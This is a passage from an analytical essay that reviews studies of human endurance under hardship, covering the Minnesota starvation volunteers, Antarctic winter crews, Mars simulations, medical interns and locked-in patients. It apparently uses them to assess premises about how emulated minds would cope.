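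The right to leave probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. The men had promised to stay, and as draftees they would presumably have returned to other civilian service if they had left. But no guards kept them from buying food, and any of them could have ended his hunger by eating. Being able to quit may have made the hunger easier to bear, because enduring it remained partly their own choice. It also makes their loyalty more impressive than that of people who could not leave.

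Unlike Appel's infantrymen, the men could count down the weeks to a known end date, and that may well have helped them stay. But their morale was lowest in the final two months, when the date was near. Some became more depressed and irritable in the first weeks of refeeding, when the worst was supposed to be over. A man who has been living for a date can be disappointed if he still feels hungry when it comes.

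Many of the men reported urges to violence, and Keys and colleagues credit both self-control and apathy with holding these back. The men's good behaviour may therefore be partly an effect of starvation itself, which leaves people little energy to rebel. A hardship that left people angry and vigorous would be a harder test of loyalty.

The experiment was also an easy test of loyalty because the men wanted what Keys wanted. They had already defied their government over a war they thought wrong. If Keys had asked them to do something that offended their consciences, the integrity that made them such reliable subjects might have made them refuse.

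### Sixty years later

Most of the psychological damage healed. The review *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports that the personality scores returned to normal as the men regained weight. But after 20 weeks of refeeding, food was still a central concern for 11 of 27 men, and Maze, a University of St Andrews blog, reports that some needed up to two years to feel normal. Even so, questionnaires given as far apart as the Millennium Cohort's could have missed the whole episode.

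The volunteers also stayed on good terms with the researchers. Time's *Medicine* reports that ten of them joined Keys and the other experimenters for a dinner of steak and potatoes in 1950 to celebrate the completion of the team's book.

For *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), Leah Kalm and Richard Semba interviewed the 18 surviving volunteers in 2003 and 2004. All 18 said they would take part again, despite how much they had suffered. Many of the participants had helped rebuild Europe or entered the ministry or diplomacy. The survivors described the experiment as a defining moment of their lives, according to American RadioWorks, and none thought it had done them major lasting harm.

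The unanimity of the 18 men is striking, but they were only half of the original group. The other half had died, and we don't know what they would have said. The survivors were also judging the experiment almost sixty years later, after it had become a source of pride. According to DeCaro's *The Minnesota Semi-Starvation Experiment*, some men in a separate follow-up had trouble remembering how depressed and irritable they had been. So the interviews are good evidence that the men came to think the suffering was worthwhile. They are poor evidence of how the men felt about it in the twenty-fourth week, which is better judged by the fact that they were still taking part.

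The volunteers could also have suffered much more. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* points out that many camp inmates and prisoners of war had lived for years on 400 to 800 calories a day or less. The Minnesota men had doctors, beds, a library and no reason to fear for their lives.

For loyalty, the experiment supports the premise that suitable people mostly hold up under great hardship, at least when they share their keepers' aims and know when the hardship will end. It weakens the premise for wellbeing, which collapsed during the hunger even though the team had chosen the men for their stability. It partly supports the premise for competence, because the men could still think well but largely stopped doing so unless someone tested them.

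## Antarctic winter crews and simulated Mars missions

People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station have enough to eat, unlike the Minnesota volunteers, and much of their hardship comes from living with one another. A dozen or so colleagues share a few rooms for most of a year, partly in complete darkness. The Minnesota men could walk into town and see other people, but an Antarctic crew may be unable to leave for months. Both groups volunteered, passed a screening and knew roughly when they would go home.

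Space agencies study Antarctic winter crews because a flight to Mars would confine people in a similar way. They have also shut volunteers into mock spacecraft and Mars bases on Earth.

### How often winter crews fall ill

In 2008 the anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas and the psychologist Peter Suedfeld published a review of polar psychology in The Lancet, using decades of published data, diaries, interviews and information from countries with permanent stations. According to Health24's *Polar madness is real* (2012), 40 to 60 percent of people on polar expeditions may suffer problems such as low mood, poor sleep, anger and conflict with co-workers, and about 5 percent become disturbed enough to need medication or therapy.

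A study of Japanese winter parties, *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, cites nearly the same rate, 5.2 percent, for psychiatric disorders diagnosed during the stay. The two figures may share some data, because Palinkas also worked on earlier counts. Mood and sleep disorders are the most common diagnoses.

One in twenty would not be a high rate among ordinary people at home, but those who fall ill in Antarctica come from a highly screened group, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Palinkas noted that many of those who cope badly had no history of mental disorder, so screening only for past illness would miss them.

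Even if each person's risk of developing a disorder is low, the chance of at least one case in a crew can be high. For twelve people who each have an independent 5 percent risk, it is 46 percent. At that rate, a station would have a case about every second winter, although nearly everyone sent there would be fine.

USC's *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health* lists irritability, fatigue, boredom, headaches, trouble concentrating, memory lapses, overeating and neglect of washing among the more common complaints. The causes are partly physical. The unusual cycle of light and dark disturbs sleep, and thyroid hormones change as the body adapts to the cold, which may contribute to depression. *The Psychologist* suggests that some of these reactions are reasonable adaptations to a dark place where little happens.

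Most people do not have to leave early. *Markers of Distress Among Antarctic Evacuees* used data from a nine-month study of 88 people at McMurdo, an American station. Four of them needed emergency evacuation, two for psychiatric reasons.

Many people also benefit from the experience. In a survey of Australians in Antarctica, positive experiences were far more common than negative ones, though people reported plenty of both. They wrote about the beauty, the companionship and their pride in having coped, and many volunteered to go back. Palinkas, in *On The Ice*, also reports fewer hospital admissions after wintering, which is some evidence against the kind of hidden damage that appeared decades later in the Israeli prisoners. The enthusiasm is weaker evidence, since people who hated the winter are unlikely to volunteer for another one.

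### The supposed slump in the third quarter

In 1991 Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed that people in isolation do worst in the third quarter of their stay, whatever its total length. If they were right, mood would depend on the fraction of the stay completed, and a crew that got through the third quarter could expect to feel somewhat better before the end.

The idea has not held up well. A meta-analysis, *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017), combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found that negative mood did not peak in the third quarter. It was worse at the start of a deployment than at the end. Perhaps preparing to leave home for a year is stressful, or people cheer up when they are about to go back.

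Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova (2021), in *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?*, reached a similar conclusion about space. They cite a review of 26 reports on emotions in spaceflight, polar stations and long simulations. Half of the reports suggested no change in negative emotions over time. Kanas's own team had studied 30 astronauts and cosmonauts on missions of four to seven months and found no significant difference between quarters. The best contrary evidence comes from the private journals of 20 astronauts, 14 of whom became less positive in the third quarter, but the researcher judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

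In Antarctica, the third quarter often coincides with the darkest and coldest part of the year, when people can hardly go outside. *Psychological hibernation in Antarctica*, a study of 27 people in two crews, found that several measures of coping, mood and sleep were lowest in that period. Its results don't separate the effect of midwinter from the effect of being more than halfway through the stay. By contrast, *Stages of Change in Mood and Behavior During a Winter in Antarctica* (Palinkas and Houseal, 2000) found that mood at the South Pole station in 1991 improved from March to August, and that anxiety and fatigue rose only after that.

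Bechtel and Berning themselves warned that people who know how long they will be away might slump in the third quarter because they think researchers expect it. Some crews do have a bad third quarter, but a station commander shouldn't relax in the first half or count on a recovery in the last few weeks.

### Mistrust at Concordia

Concordia, a French and Italian station high on the Antarctic plateau, is 560 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. No outside help can reach it from mid-February to mid-November. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed twelve members of one winter crew, all of whom had passed medical and psychological screening. The crew answered questionnaires in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. For two weeks before each round, they wore chest sensors that recorded when two people faced each other at close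 range.

Loneliness and conflict increased over the winter, the team became less cohesive, and people rated their own work lower. Some also became more suspicious. The average score for believing that others were watching or gossiping about them rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6, which is still near the bottom of the 16-to-80 scale. But one person scored above 40, which the researchers class as severe, on both this scale and another for the belief that others meant harm.

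The researchers doubted that anyone so paranoid could function in such a close team, so they repeated the analysis without that person and still found the rise between months 3 and 6. Their doubt is understandable, but the scores might be accurate, in which case someone at Concordia kept working while convinced that colleagues were hostile.

When crew members spent more time close to others, they did not report less loneliness, and they tended to report more conflict and suspicion. The sensors recorded arguments and friendly chats in the same way, so this may only mean that people who quarrel stand near each other. Crew members also sometimes took their sensors off, occasionally because they wanted to withdraw, which makes the contact figures less reliable. The French and the Italians increasingly kept to themselves as the winter went on.

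All of this comes from a single crew, and Cantisani and colleagues warn against treating it as inevitable. They cite a comparison of three South Pole winter crews that developed very differently. Crews at the same station, chosen with the same kind of screening, can have a good winter or a bad one, depending partly on the mix of people.

The drop in self-rated performance may also overstate the real decline, because people under strain can underrate their own abilities, as the Minnesota men did. The 2024 paper *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* cites several long isolation studies, including Antarctic ones, in which the group's thinking did not get worse overall. Some individuals did decline, including people with depressive symptoms or with high stress and too little sleep.

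### Six men in Moscow

The longest Mars simulation took place in Moscow. Six men entered a set of sealed modules with a volume of 550 cubic metres on 3 June 2010 and left on 4 November 2011, after 520 days. They were 27 to 38 years old, with astronaut-like backgrounds such as engineering, medicine and the military. Russia had chosen three, the European Space Agency two and China one. They maintained the equipment, took part in experiments, dealt with staged emergencies and simulated a Mars landing halfway through. For most of the time, messages to and from mission control were delayed. The men were paid and could quit at any time.

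In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) gave the men the same tests every week. These included questionnaires on depression, mood and conflict, ratings of stress, tiredness and sleep, and a three-minute alertness test in which a man pressed a button as soon as a counter appeared. Wristbands recorded movement and light throughout. The men missed no tests in 74 weeks.

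On average the crew did well, with low stress and hardly any depression. But the individual men, labelled a to f, fared very differently from one another. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 0 to 100. The second column is a pre-mission score for how strongly each man tended to present himself in a good light.

| Man | Good light | Stress | Tiredness | Unhappiness | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
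| a | 81 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Split his sleep between night and day |
| b | 69 | 0 | 12 | 10 | Drifted onto a 25-hour day |
| c | 56 | 22 | 42 | 21 | None |
| d | 56 | 1 | 9 | 3 | None |
| e | 25 | 31 | 37 | 50 | Depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks |
| f | 81 | 32 | 42 | 35 | Worsening insomnia |

Man e's symptoms were usually slight but reached the level of mild or moderate depression in eight of the 74 weeks. Man f slept about six and a half hours a day and was the only one whose alertness suffered, accounting for 64 percent of the crew's missed signals. For a fifth of the mission, men a and b were asleep while the other four were awake, or the reverse, which would be a problem on a spacecraft that needed everyone awake at a fixed hour. Basner and colleagues count only men c and d as free of both distress and disturbed behaviour.

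Man e may have been the most honest of the six as well as the unhappiest. He had by far the lowest score for presenting himself well, and the researchers suspect that some of the others kept quiet about their troubles. The depression questionnaire partly supports this suspicion. It covers tiredness and changes in sleep, but a, b and c reported no symptoms in any week, even though b's sleep times were shifting around the clock and c rated himself about as tired as the insomniac. (They may have thought these problems too normal to mention.) However, f also liked to present himself well and still admitted to a lot of stress.

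The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. Men e and f made 85 percent of these reports. Blaming outsiders may help a crew get along, but mission control needs the crew's trust in an emergency. None of the conflicts led anyone to leave or caused a serious crisis. In an earlier isolation study at the same institute, a volunteer quit on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. Basner and colleagues mention that the groups in that study had not known one another or trained together beforehand, whereas the Mars crew had.

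Six people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. If the men had been a random sample of similar volunteers, two untroubled men out of six would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere between about 4 and 78 percent. The simulation is more informative about how each man's troubles developed, because each man was measured many times. More than half the variation in their ratings came from stable differences between the men. Most of the patterns appeared fairly early and then persisted, so time alone did not solve the problems of the men who struggled.

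### Two years of simulated Mars in Houston

NASA has since run two simulations of life on Mars, called CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). Each confined four volunteers for 378 days in a 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. The first crew came out in July 2024. In Texas Standard's *Back on ‘Earth’*, Suzanne Bell of NASA called their mission "an incredible success" and said the "astronaut-like" crew stayed intact throughout.

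The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) reports that the second crew entered on 19 October 2025 and came out on 31 October 2026. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, called it "a hell of a year" and described the four as living in captivity of their own free will. They had no windows and no live calls with family or friends, according to Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*. They grew crops, repaired equipment and went on simulated walks outside, while NASA deliberately imposed shortages and equipment failures. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2* describes a 22-minute communication delay and a two-week blackout. Such a blackout imitates the period when Mars passes behind the Sun, and it leaves a crew without NASA email or advice from mission control.

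The crew made their first public remarks with two weeks of evaluations still to come. NASA has published news, podcasts and photographs about the second mission, but no psychological results from either mission seem to have appeared yet. All eight people finished. We can't tell from cheerful speeches on the day of release how they slept, whether they got on, or whether one of them was as unhappy as man e in Moscow.

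Together with the Moscow crew, that makes fourteen people out of fourteen who stayed to the end of a year or more. But even if each volunteer had a one in ten chance of quitting, all fourteen would still stay about 23 percent of the time.

### An assault at SANAE IV

South Africa's Antarctic station, SANAE IV, houses its winter staff for about 13 months. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment (DFFE), which supervises the station, assesses candidates' technical skills, psychology, medical history and past relationships with other people. Everyone it interviews must first pass an independent psychometric assessment of whether they can cope with isolation and live with others in confined spaces. The team trains together before sailing. DFFE's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica* states that all was in order when the ship left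 for Antarctica on 1 February 2025.

On 27 February the department received a report that one of the nine team members had assaulted another. Arab News' *Fear at Antarctica base as researcher assaults colleague and makes threats* identifies the victim as the base leader. South Africa's Sunday Times had seen an email in which a team member pleaded for help, called the accused man's behaviour deeply disturbing, and wondered who would be the next victim. The newspaper also reported an alleged death threat.

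The department had professionals mediate remotely almost every day. It said the accused man had undergone further psychological evaluation, expressed remorse and apologised in writing to the victim. It was also investigating allegations of sexual harassment, but denied reports of a sexual assault. In March, Princewill (2025) reported in the CNN article *Fear in Antarctic base as research team member is accused of assault* that the department had no plans to bring anyone home.

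People disagree about whether the department missed a chance to prevent this. Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reports a claim that people had raised concerns about the man while he could still have gone home on the ship. The department replied that no incident had required anyone to return to Cape Town, and that it would have replaced the person immediately if one had. If the claim is true, the screening failed, and a later warning from people who had lived with him did not get him removed.

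The trouble started less than four weeks after the ship sailed, so months of isolation can't explain it. We also can't tell much from one widely reported case about how often screening fails, because peaceful winters don't make the news. But SANAE IV had the precautions that people usually recommend, including joint training, and its team of nine still had a crisis.

### What these crews had to lean on

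All these people had colleagues, who both comforted them and caused trouble. In Moscow, the others most often named the two untroubled men as the people they talked to. Having someone like that in the crew may help the rest, though it's also easier to be sociable when you feel well. Palinkas reports that crews that split into cliques do worse.

Contact with home varied between crews. About 15 military staff spend a year at Argentina's Belgrano II station with only radio and the internet for outside contact, according to *Chronotype delay and sleep disturbances shaped by the Antarctic polar night*. In some shorter simulations, each volunteer had a private weekly conversation with a psychologist, a doctor and family, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. After the assault at SANAE IV, the department could offer little more than outside counselling,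 which gave the frightened team members somebody to talk to but did not separate them from the man they feared.

Work filled the crews' days and gave them a reason to be there. A member of the first CHAPEA crew spoke to NASA about "being part of something greater than oneself". The Moscow crew was scheduled for 91 experiments, though not all needed the men's active help. The men rated their workload lower after the first quarter and became less active, so Basner and colleagues recommend preparing crews for boredom.

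Each crew also had a planned return date, and all of them kept a daily routine, light, sound and movement, which people in sensory deprivation lose. It is hard to judge how much any of these helped, because none of the studies includes a similar crew that went without it.

The Mars simulations and Antarctic stations differed most in the prospect of rescue. Volunteers in Houston and Moscow were in large cities and could have left for a hospital. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* explains that Antarctic stations usually have one doctor and limited medical supplies, and that evacuation is expensive and difficult even when it is possible. A rescue team may need several days to reach Belgrano II in good weather. At Concordia, two people left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements and were replaced, but this would have been impossible in midwinter. Everyone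 in the Mars simulations finished, but they could have left, so their completion is better evidence of commitment than of how they would have felt if trapped.

The winter crews and Mars simulations support the premise that suitable people mostly stay well and competent under great hardship when they have company, useful work and a date of return. The premise is weaker for any project that needs every member to stay well, since a screened crew of a dozen has roughly an even chance of including someone who develops a disorder. The evidence that people stay loyal under hardship is only modest, because most of these people wanted the same thing as the organisations that sent them.

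## Doctors in their first year of hospital training

American doctors in their first year of hospital training, called interns, have far too much to do, whereas the Moscow crew needed preparing for boredom. Interns chose the profession, competed for places at medical school and then at a hospital, and know that the year will end. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of interns across the United States in 2002 and 2003. In nearly half of the months they reported on, interns worked five or more shifts of at least 24 hours and averaged 79 hours a week. Long shifts lasted 32 hours on average.

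Hospitals can change these schedules, so researchers have been able to randomly assign interns to harder or easier ones and compare the results, which they could not do with prisoners of war.

### How many interns become depressed

Srijan Sen of the University of Michigan leads the Intern Health Study, which has recruited new interns since 2007. In 2010 his team reported on 740 interns at 13 hospitals, the largest study of its kind at the time according to The Hospitalist's *Moderate or Worse Depression Seen in Quarter of Interns*. The interns filled in the PHQ-9 questionnaire before they started work and every three months afterwards. They rated how often they had had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, for a total score from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression, though it isn't a diagnosis.

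The average score rose from 2.4 before the internship to 6.4 during it. The share of interns scoring 10 or more rose from 3.9 percent to an average of 25.7 percent.

Part of the rise might just be exhaustion, since two of the symptoms are tiredness and poor sleep, which would be expected in anyone who works eighty hours a week. But NEJM Journal Watch reports that all nine symptoms became more common, including thoughts of death. Only 2.3 percent of the interns scored in the range for severe depression.

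Later cohorts look similar. *Prevalence and risk factors for depression among training physicians* followed 7,028 American interns and 1,006 Chinese ones, and in both countries about 35 percent reached the threshold for depression at least once during the year. So roughly a quarter of interns are depressed at any given time, and about a third at some point. According to Gavin, in *Medical training takes a mental toll*, the rise in American interns' symptoms over the year shrank by a quarter between 2007 and 2019, while working hours fell by 11 percent and sleep increased by nearly 5 percent. The rise shrank even though the later interns started with more risk factors for depression.

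Most doctors who become depressed as interns recover. Kim, Sinco and colleagues (2024), in *Duration of New-Onset Depressive Symptoms During Medical Residency*, followed 858 doctors for up to ten years, excluding anyone who was already depressed before the internship. A year after the internship, 22 percent of those who had become depressed as interns were still (or again) above the threshold for depression, compared with 7 percent of the others. After eight years, when most were practising independently, the figures were 9 percent and 4 percent. Neither group's average depression score returned to its pre-internship level during the study.

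Kim and colleagues adjusted for earlier depression and for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, but they still can't tell whether the internship left lasting damage or exposed a vulnerability that those doctors already had. Only 56 percent of the doctors they invited agreed to take part, so the figures could be too high or too low.

### Longer weeks, more symptoms

Another paper from the Intern Health Study covered more than 17,000 interns over 11 years. Gavin reports in *Stressed at work?* that depression scores rose by an average of 1.8 points among interns who worked 40 to 45 hours a week, and by 5.2 points among those who worked more than 90. Interns with very long weeks were also more likely to score in the range for moderate to severe depression. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the interns, such as family background and stressful events outside work.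 But programmes with very long hours may also be harsher in ways that nobody measured.

The pandemic provided a rough test of this. In spring 2020 hospitals cancelled non-urgent appointments and operations, and many interns suddenly had less work. Cleary, Pereira-Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Depression Risk and Work Hours in Training Physicians*, found that the average working week among 1,201 American interns fell from 62 hours to 50. Their depression scores fell from 5.5 to 4.9, while depression in the general population was rising. By autumn both hours and symptoms had nearly returned to their old levels. Much the same happened to interns in Shanghai during the 2022 lockdown.

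Cleary and colleagues estimate that the shorter hours account for 62 percent of the American improvement. That is a large share of a small change, about 0.3 points on a 27-point scale. If the figures from the 17,000 interns applied directly, working twelve fewer hours a week would have lowered scores by about 0.8 points. Perhaps the change was smaller because symptoms take longer than a few months to fade, or because the larger study partly measured the effects of other faults in programmes with long hours. Long hours seem to make interns more depressed, but depression also increases among interns who work a fairly normal week.

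### Serious errors in two intensive care units

Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, tested the effect of long shifts on the quality of interns' work in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, stayed overnight every third night, and could be on duty for 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, four interns shared it and worked no more than about 16 hours at a time. Each intern worked one schedule in one unit and the other schedule in the other unit, with the pairing decided at random. The new schedule cut the working week by nearly 20 hours and added almost an hour of sleep a day.

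Physicians followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours and wrote down anything that looked like a mistake. Two other doctors then judged each incident without knowing which schedule the intern had been on.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Interns' serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
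| Reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Injured the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |

Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The difference was greatest in diagnosis, with 24 serious errors on the traditional schedule and only three on the new one. But the difference in injuries to patients could easily be due to chance, and about the same share of patients died on each schedule. The trial was too small to settle whether patients came to more harm on the traditional schedule. The researchers calculated that it had only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference in the injuries that interns caused.

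Patients did not suffer more, largely because other people caught the interns' mistakes. One intern reported that a patient with heart failure was stable and had taken in only 20 millilitres more fluid than they had lost. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another check, and the senior resident worked out that the real figure was 2,000 millilitres.

The observers inevitably knew which schedule they were watching, and this may have affected what they wrote down. Some of the improvement may also have come from having an extra intern.

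### What interns reported about themselves

Barger and colleagues tested whether the same thing happened outside one Boston hospital. They collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns and compared each intern's months with that same intern's other months, so differences in personality or skill could not explain the result. Interns reported a significant error that they blamed on fatigue in 3.8 percent of months without long shifts, 9.8 percent of months with one to four, and 16 percent of months with five or more. They also reported more patient injuries and deaths from such errors in months with many long shifts.

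The survey probably exaggerates the effect, because interns reported whether they believed that sleep deprivation or fatigue had caused an error. Someone who has just worked several 32-hour shifts is more likely to blame fatigue for a mistake they would have made anyway. Errors that interns blamed on other causes increased much less. Interns may also have had easier assignments in the months without long shifts, although the pattern was the same when Barger and colleagues looked only at months on hospital wards.

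Interns slept about 14 hours less in months with five or more long shifts than in months with none. That averages less than half an hour a night, but on some nights an intern hardly slept at all, which could help explain why errors quadrupled when the average loss seems so small. Interns were also tired in the months without long shifts, and in 46 percent of those months they fell asleep in at least one lecture.

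### Why the larger trials found so little

In 2011 American regulators limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch. Two large trials then compared this rule with a flexible one that allowed longer shifts. In the surgical trial, patient outcomes were equivalent under the two rules (NEJM Journal Watch). The other trial, iCOMPARE, randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programmes to one rule or the other. In the programmes with flexible hours, 12.5 percent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 12.6 percent the year before (Physician's Weekly, 2019). AHRQ's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules* (2019) reports no significant difference between the two groups in deaths or other measures of patient safety. The regulators later withdrew the 16-hour limit.

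These results are compatible with Landrigan's, because the trials compared different things. Interns in both groups of the large trials could work up to 80 hours a week, and in iCOMPARE those on flexible schedules slept about as much as the others. *The Recovery Deficit* objects that both groups in iCOMPARE were short of sleep. Because the amount they slept hardly differed, the trial provides little evidence about the effects of lost sleep.

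Death rates are also a very insensitive measure of an intern's competence. In Boston, only about one in seven of the interns' serious errors injured anyone, and patients' survival depends far more on how ill they are. iCOMPARE's test allowed for a difference of up to one percentage point in the death rate, which is about one extra death for every twelve that occurred anyway, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

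Shorter shifts also have drawbacks. Patients still need care at night, so doctors must hand them over more often or look after more of them at once. *Does our sleep debt affect patients’ safety?* describes research from New York in which complications were more frequent when a stand-in covered for the patient's usual doctor. A tired doctor who knows the patient may sometimes do better than a rested stand-in.

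In a trial in children's intensive care units, doctors on shorter shifts slept more but made about one and a half times as many serious errors. *Medical shift work* reports that they got less than four hours' sleep in 9 percent of 24-hour periods, compared with 25 percent on the long schedule. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* adds that the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. Landrigan's team had added a fourth intern, which probably helped them avoid this problem.

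*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies. In the randomised trials, shorter shifts had no significant effect on patient deaths. Observational studies linked shifts of 16 hours or less to fewer deaths, but most compared hospitals before and after a rule change, and treatments may have improved over the same period. Doctors generally slept better and had more satisfying personal lives on shorter shifts.

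### Sleep, hours, control and responsibility

Lost sleep is the best-supported cause of the interns' errors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which doctors in training performed 1.5 standard deviations worse after less than 30 hours awake. At that level, a typical doctor would perform worse than about 93 percent of rested colleagues. Soldiers on exercise also lost much of their sharpness from lack of sleep. The people running an emulation might spare it this part of the hardship, for example by restarting it from a state saved when it was rested.

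Long hours do harm partly by cutting into sleep, and the studies of depression can't fully separate the effects of long hours from those of lost sleep. But long hours also take away time with friends and family and time to recover from a bad day, and more sleep would not make up for all of that.

Lack of control is much harder to assess because none of the large trials gave interns any more of it. The "flexible" rules were flexible for the people in charge. As NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)* explains, they allowed programme directors to extend shifts beyond 16 hours. Interns have little say over when they work, and quitting would put years of study at risk. There is better evidence on how seniors treat them. In research on 54 programmes, interns were more often depressed where they reported the longest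 hours and the least helpful feedback, according to Healthcare Finance News' *Chance of depression in new doctors depends on where they train*. (Depressed interns may also judge their teachers more harshly.)

Responsibility seems to hurt people mainly when something goes wrong. Sen's team found that interns who were more depressed before they started later reported more errors, and that interns who reported errors became more depressed. An exhausted intern could therefore make a mistake, become depressed, and be more likely to make another. But the pandemic is some evidence that responsibility isn't the main cause of depression. In spring 2020 interns had more reason to fear for their patients and themselves, yet their symptoms eased when their hours fell. An emulation doing important work would still carry responsibility even if it were well rested.

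### Workers who keep going

Most interns appear to finish their training and go on practising medicine. The evidence is mostly indirect, since Daitch and colleagues found no study of whether shift length affects how many doctors drop out. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants were in independent practice eight years later, but doctors who had left medicine may have been less willing to answer surveys about it.

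Staying is also an imperfect sign of loyalty when leaving is so hard. *Physician burnout, associated factors, and their effects on work performance*, a survey of interns in Thailand, found that 79 percent had considered resigning. Only 15 percent of those contacted replied, and unhappy interns may have been more likely to reply. The figures on working hours also look wrong, because the survey reports an average of 69 hours a week but also that 81 percent worked more than 80.

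In 2003, regulators introduced an 80-hour weekly limit and related rules for American interns. Over the following year, 84 percent of interns reported working more than the rules allowed, according to research that Barger and colleagues cite. Some probably did so out of devotion to their patients, and others probably felt they had no choice.

Supervisors can easily miss how badly such people are doing. An intern who scores 12 on a confidential questionnaire can still turn up and treat patients. In 2019 only 38 percent of depressed interns were getting professional help, up from 14 percent in 2007. Many people in Landrigan's trial thought communication had become worse on the new schedule, even though interns were making fewer serious errors. The interns' own reports missed some of the errors that observers recorded. Daitch and colleagues also describe a trial in which emergency doctors' thinking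 got worse after a 24-hour shift, but how tired they felt was a poor guide to their performance. Asking workers whether they can carry on is therefore not a reliable check.

Supervisors who do notice may try to toughen people up. Researchers from the Intern Health Study, writing for the Association of American Medical Colleges, argue that teaching resilience has not been enough and that training conditions have to change. The interns were already a highly selected group.

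Evidence from interns supports the premise that suitable people mostly hold up under great hardship if holding up means staying in the job, though researchers have measured how many stay poorly. The evidence weakens the premise if holding up means staying well, since about a quarter of this capable and committed group are depressed at any given time. It partly supports the premise if holding up means staying competent, because exhausted interns still do useful work but depend on other people to catch many of their mistakes.

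## People cut off from body and senses

The soldiers, prisoners, polar crews and interns all had bodies they could move and senses that worked. Dourado predicted that disembodied minds, which have neither, would go insane. The nearest human parallels to an emulation with a poor virtual body are people who have lost almost all use of their bodies, and students in the 1950s who were paid to spend days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch.

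### Happy and unhappy patients

A person with locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. The usual cause is a stroke in the front of the brainstem, where the nerves carrying commands from brain to body run close together. Thinking and hearing survive (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024, *Locked‐in syndrome*), and sight usually does too. In the classic form, patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down, so they can spell out words in code. Many later regain a little movement in a finger, a foot or the head. In the total form, even the eyes stop moving, and the patient has no way to communicate (Halan, Ortiz and colleagues, 2021, *Locked-In Syndrome*). Surveys of locked-in patients therefore miss people with this form, who are the worst cases.

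Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) reported the largest survey of its time in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*. In 2008 they wrote to 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. These 65 had been locked in for one to 28 years, with a median of eight.

People asked how life is going may make allowances for their circumstances, so the researchers had each patient rate the present on a personal scale, where +5 was the best period of their life before the stroke and −5 was the worst period ever. They classed anyone at 0 or above as happy. By that rule, 47 patients (72 percent) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 percent) were unhappy, with a median of −4.

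Half the patients said they were severely restricted in getting back to a normal life, and only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. But 82 percent were comfortable with their personal relationships.

Unhappy patients were more likely to be anxious, to have recovered no speech and to have been locked in for a shorter time. They were also less satisfied with how much they could get out, with their leisure and with their ability to cope with what happened in their lives. Having a partner, living at home, income and religion made no detectable difference, though with only 18 unhappy people the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Together, the factors the researchers measured explained 38 percent of the variation in wellbeing. They had no data on personality, which might explain some of the rest.

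Four of the 59 patients who answered the question about euthanasia (7 percent) said they wanted it. Far more (58 percent) did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy patients. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates what "happy" means. Someone can enjoy life and still not want to go through another medical emergency to keep it, but some patients may also have rated their happiness a little too high.

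### The 103 missing patients

Of the 168 patients invited, 103 are missing from the results because they never replied or skipped important questions. The share of those invited who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28 percent, if all the missing patients were unhappy, to 89 percent, if all of them were happy. Neither extreme is plausible, but the missing patients were probably worse off on average. The 26 who replied but skipped important questions had more pain and less education than the other respondents, and people with more pain or less education tend to be less satisfied.

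Members of a patients' association may also be better connected than other patients. More than half of the 65 had recovered some speech, and 70 percent could move a limb a little. A helper also had to take down the answers, and a man who depends on his wife for everything may not want to spell out to her, letter by letter, that he is miserable.

Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, which suggests that people adapt, perhaps by gradually replacing ambitions they can no longer pursue. But Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may die sooner, leaving the happy ones to answer surveys.

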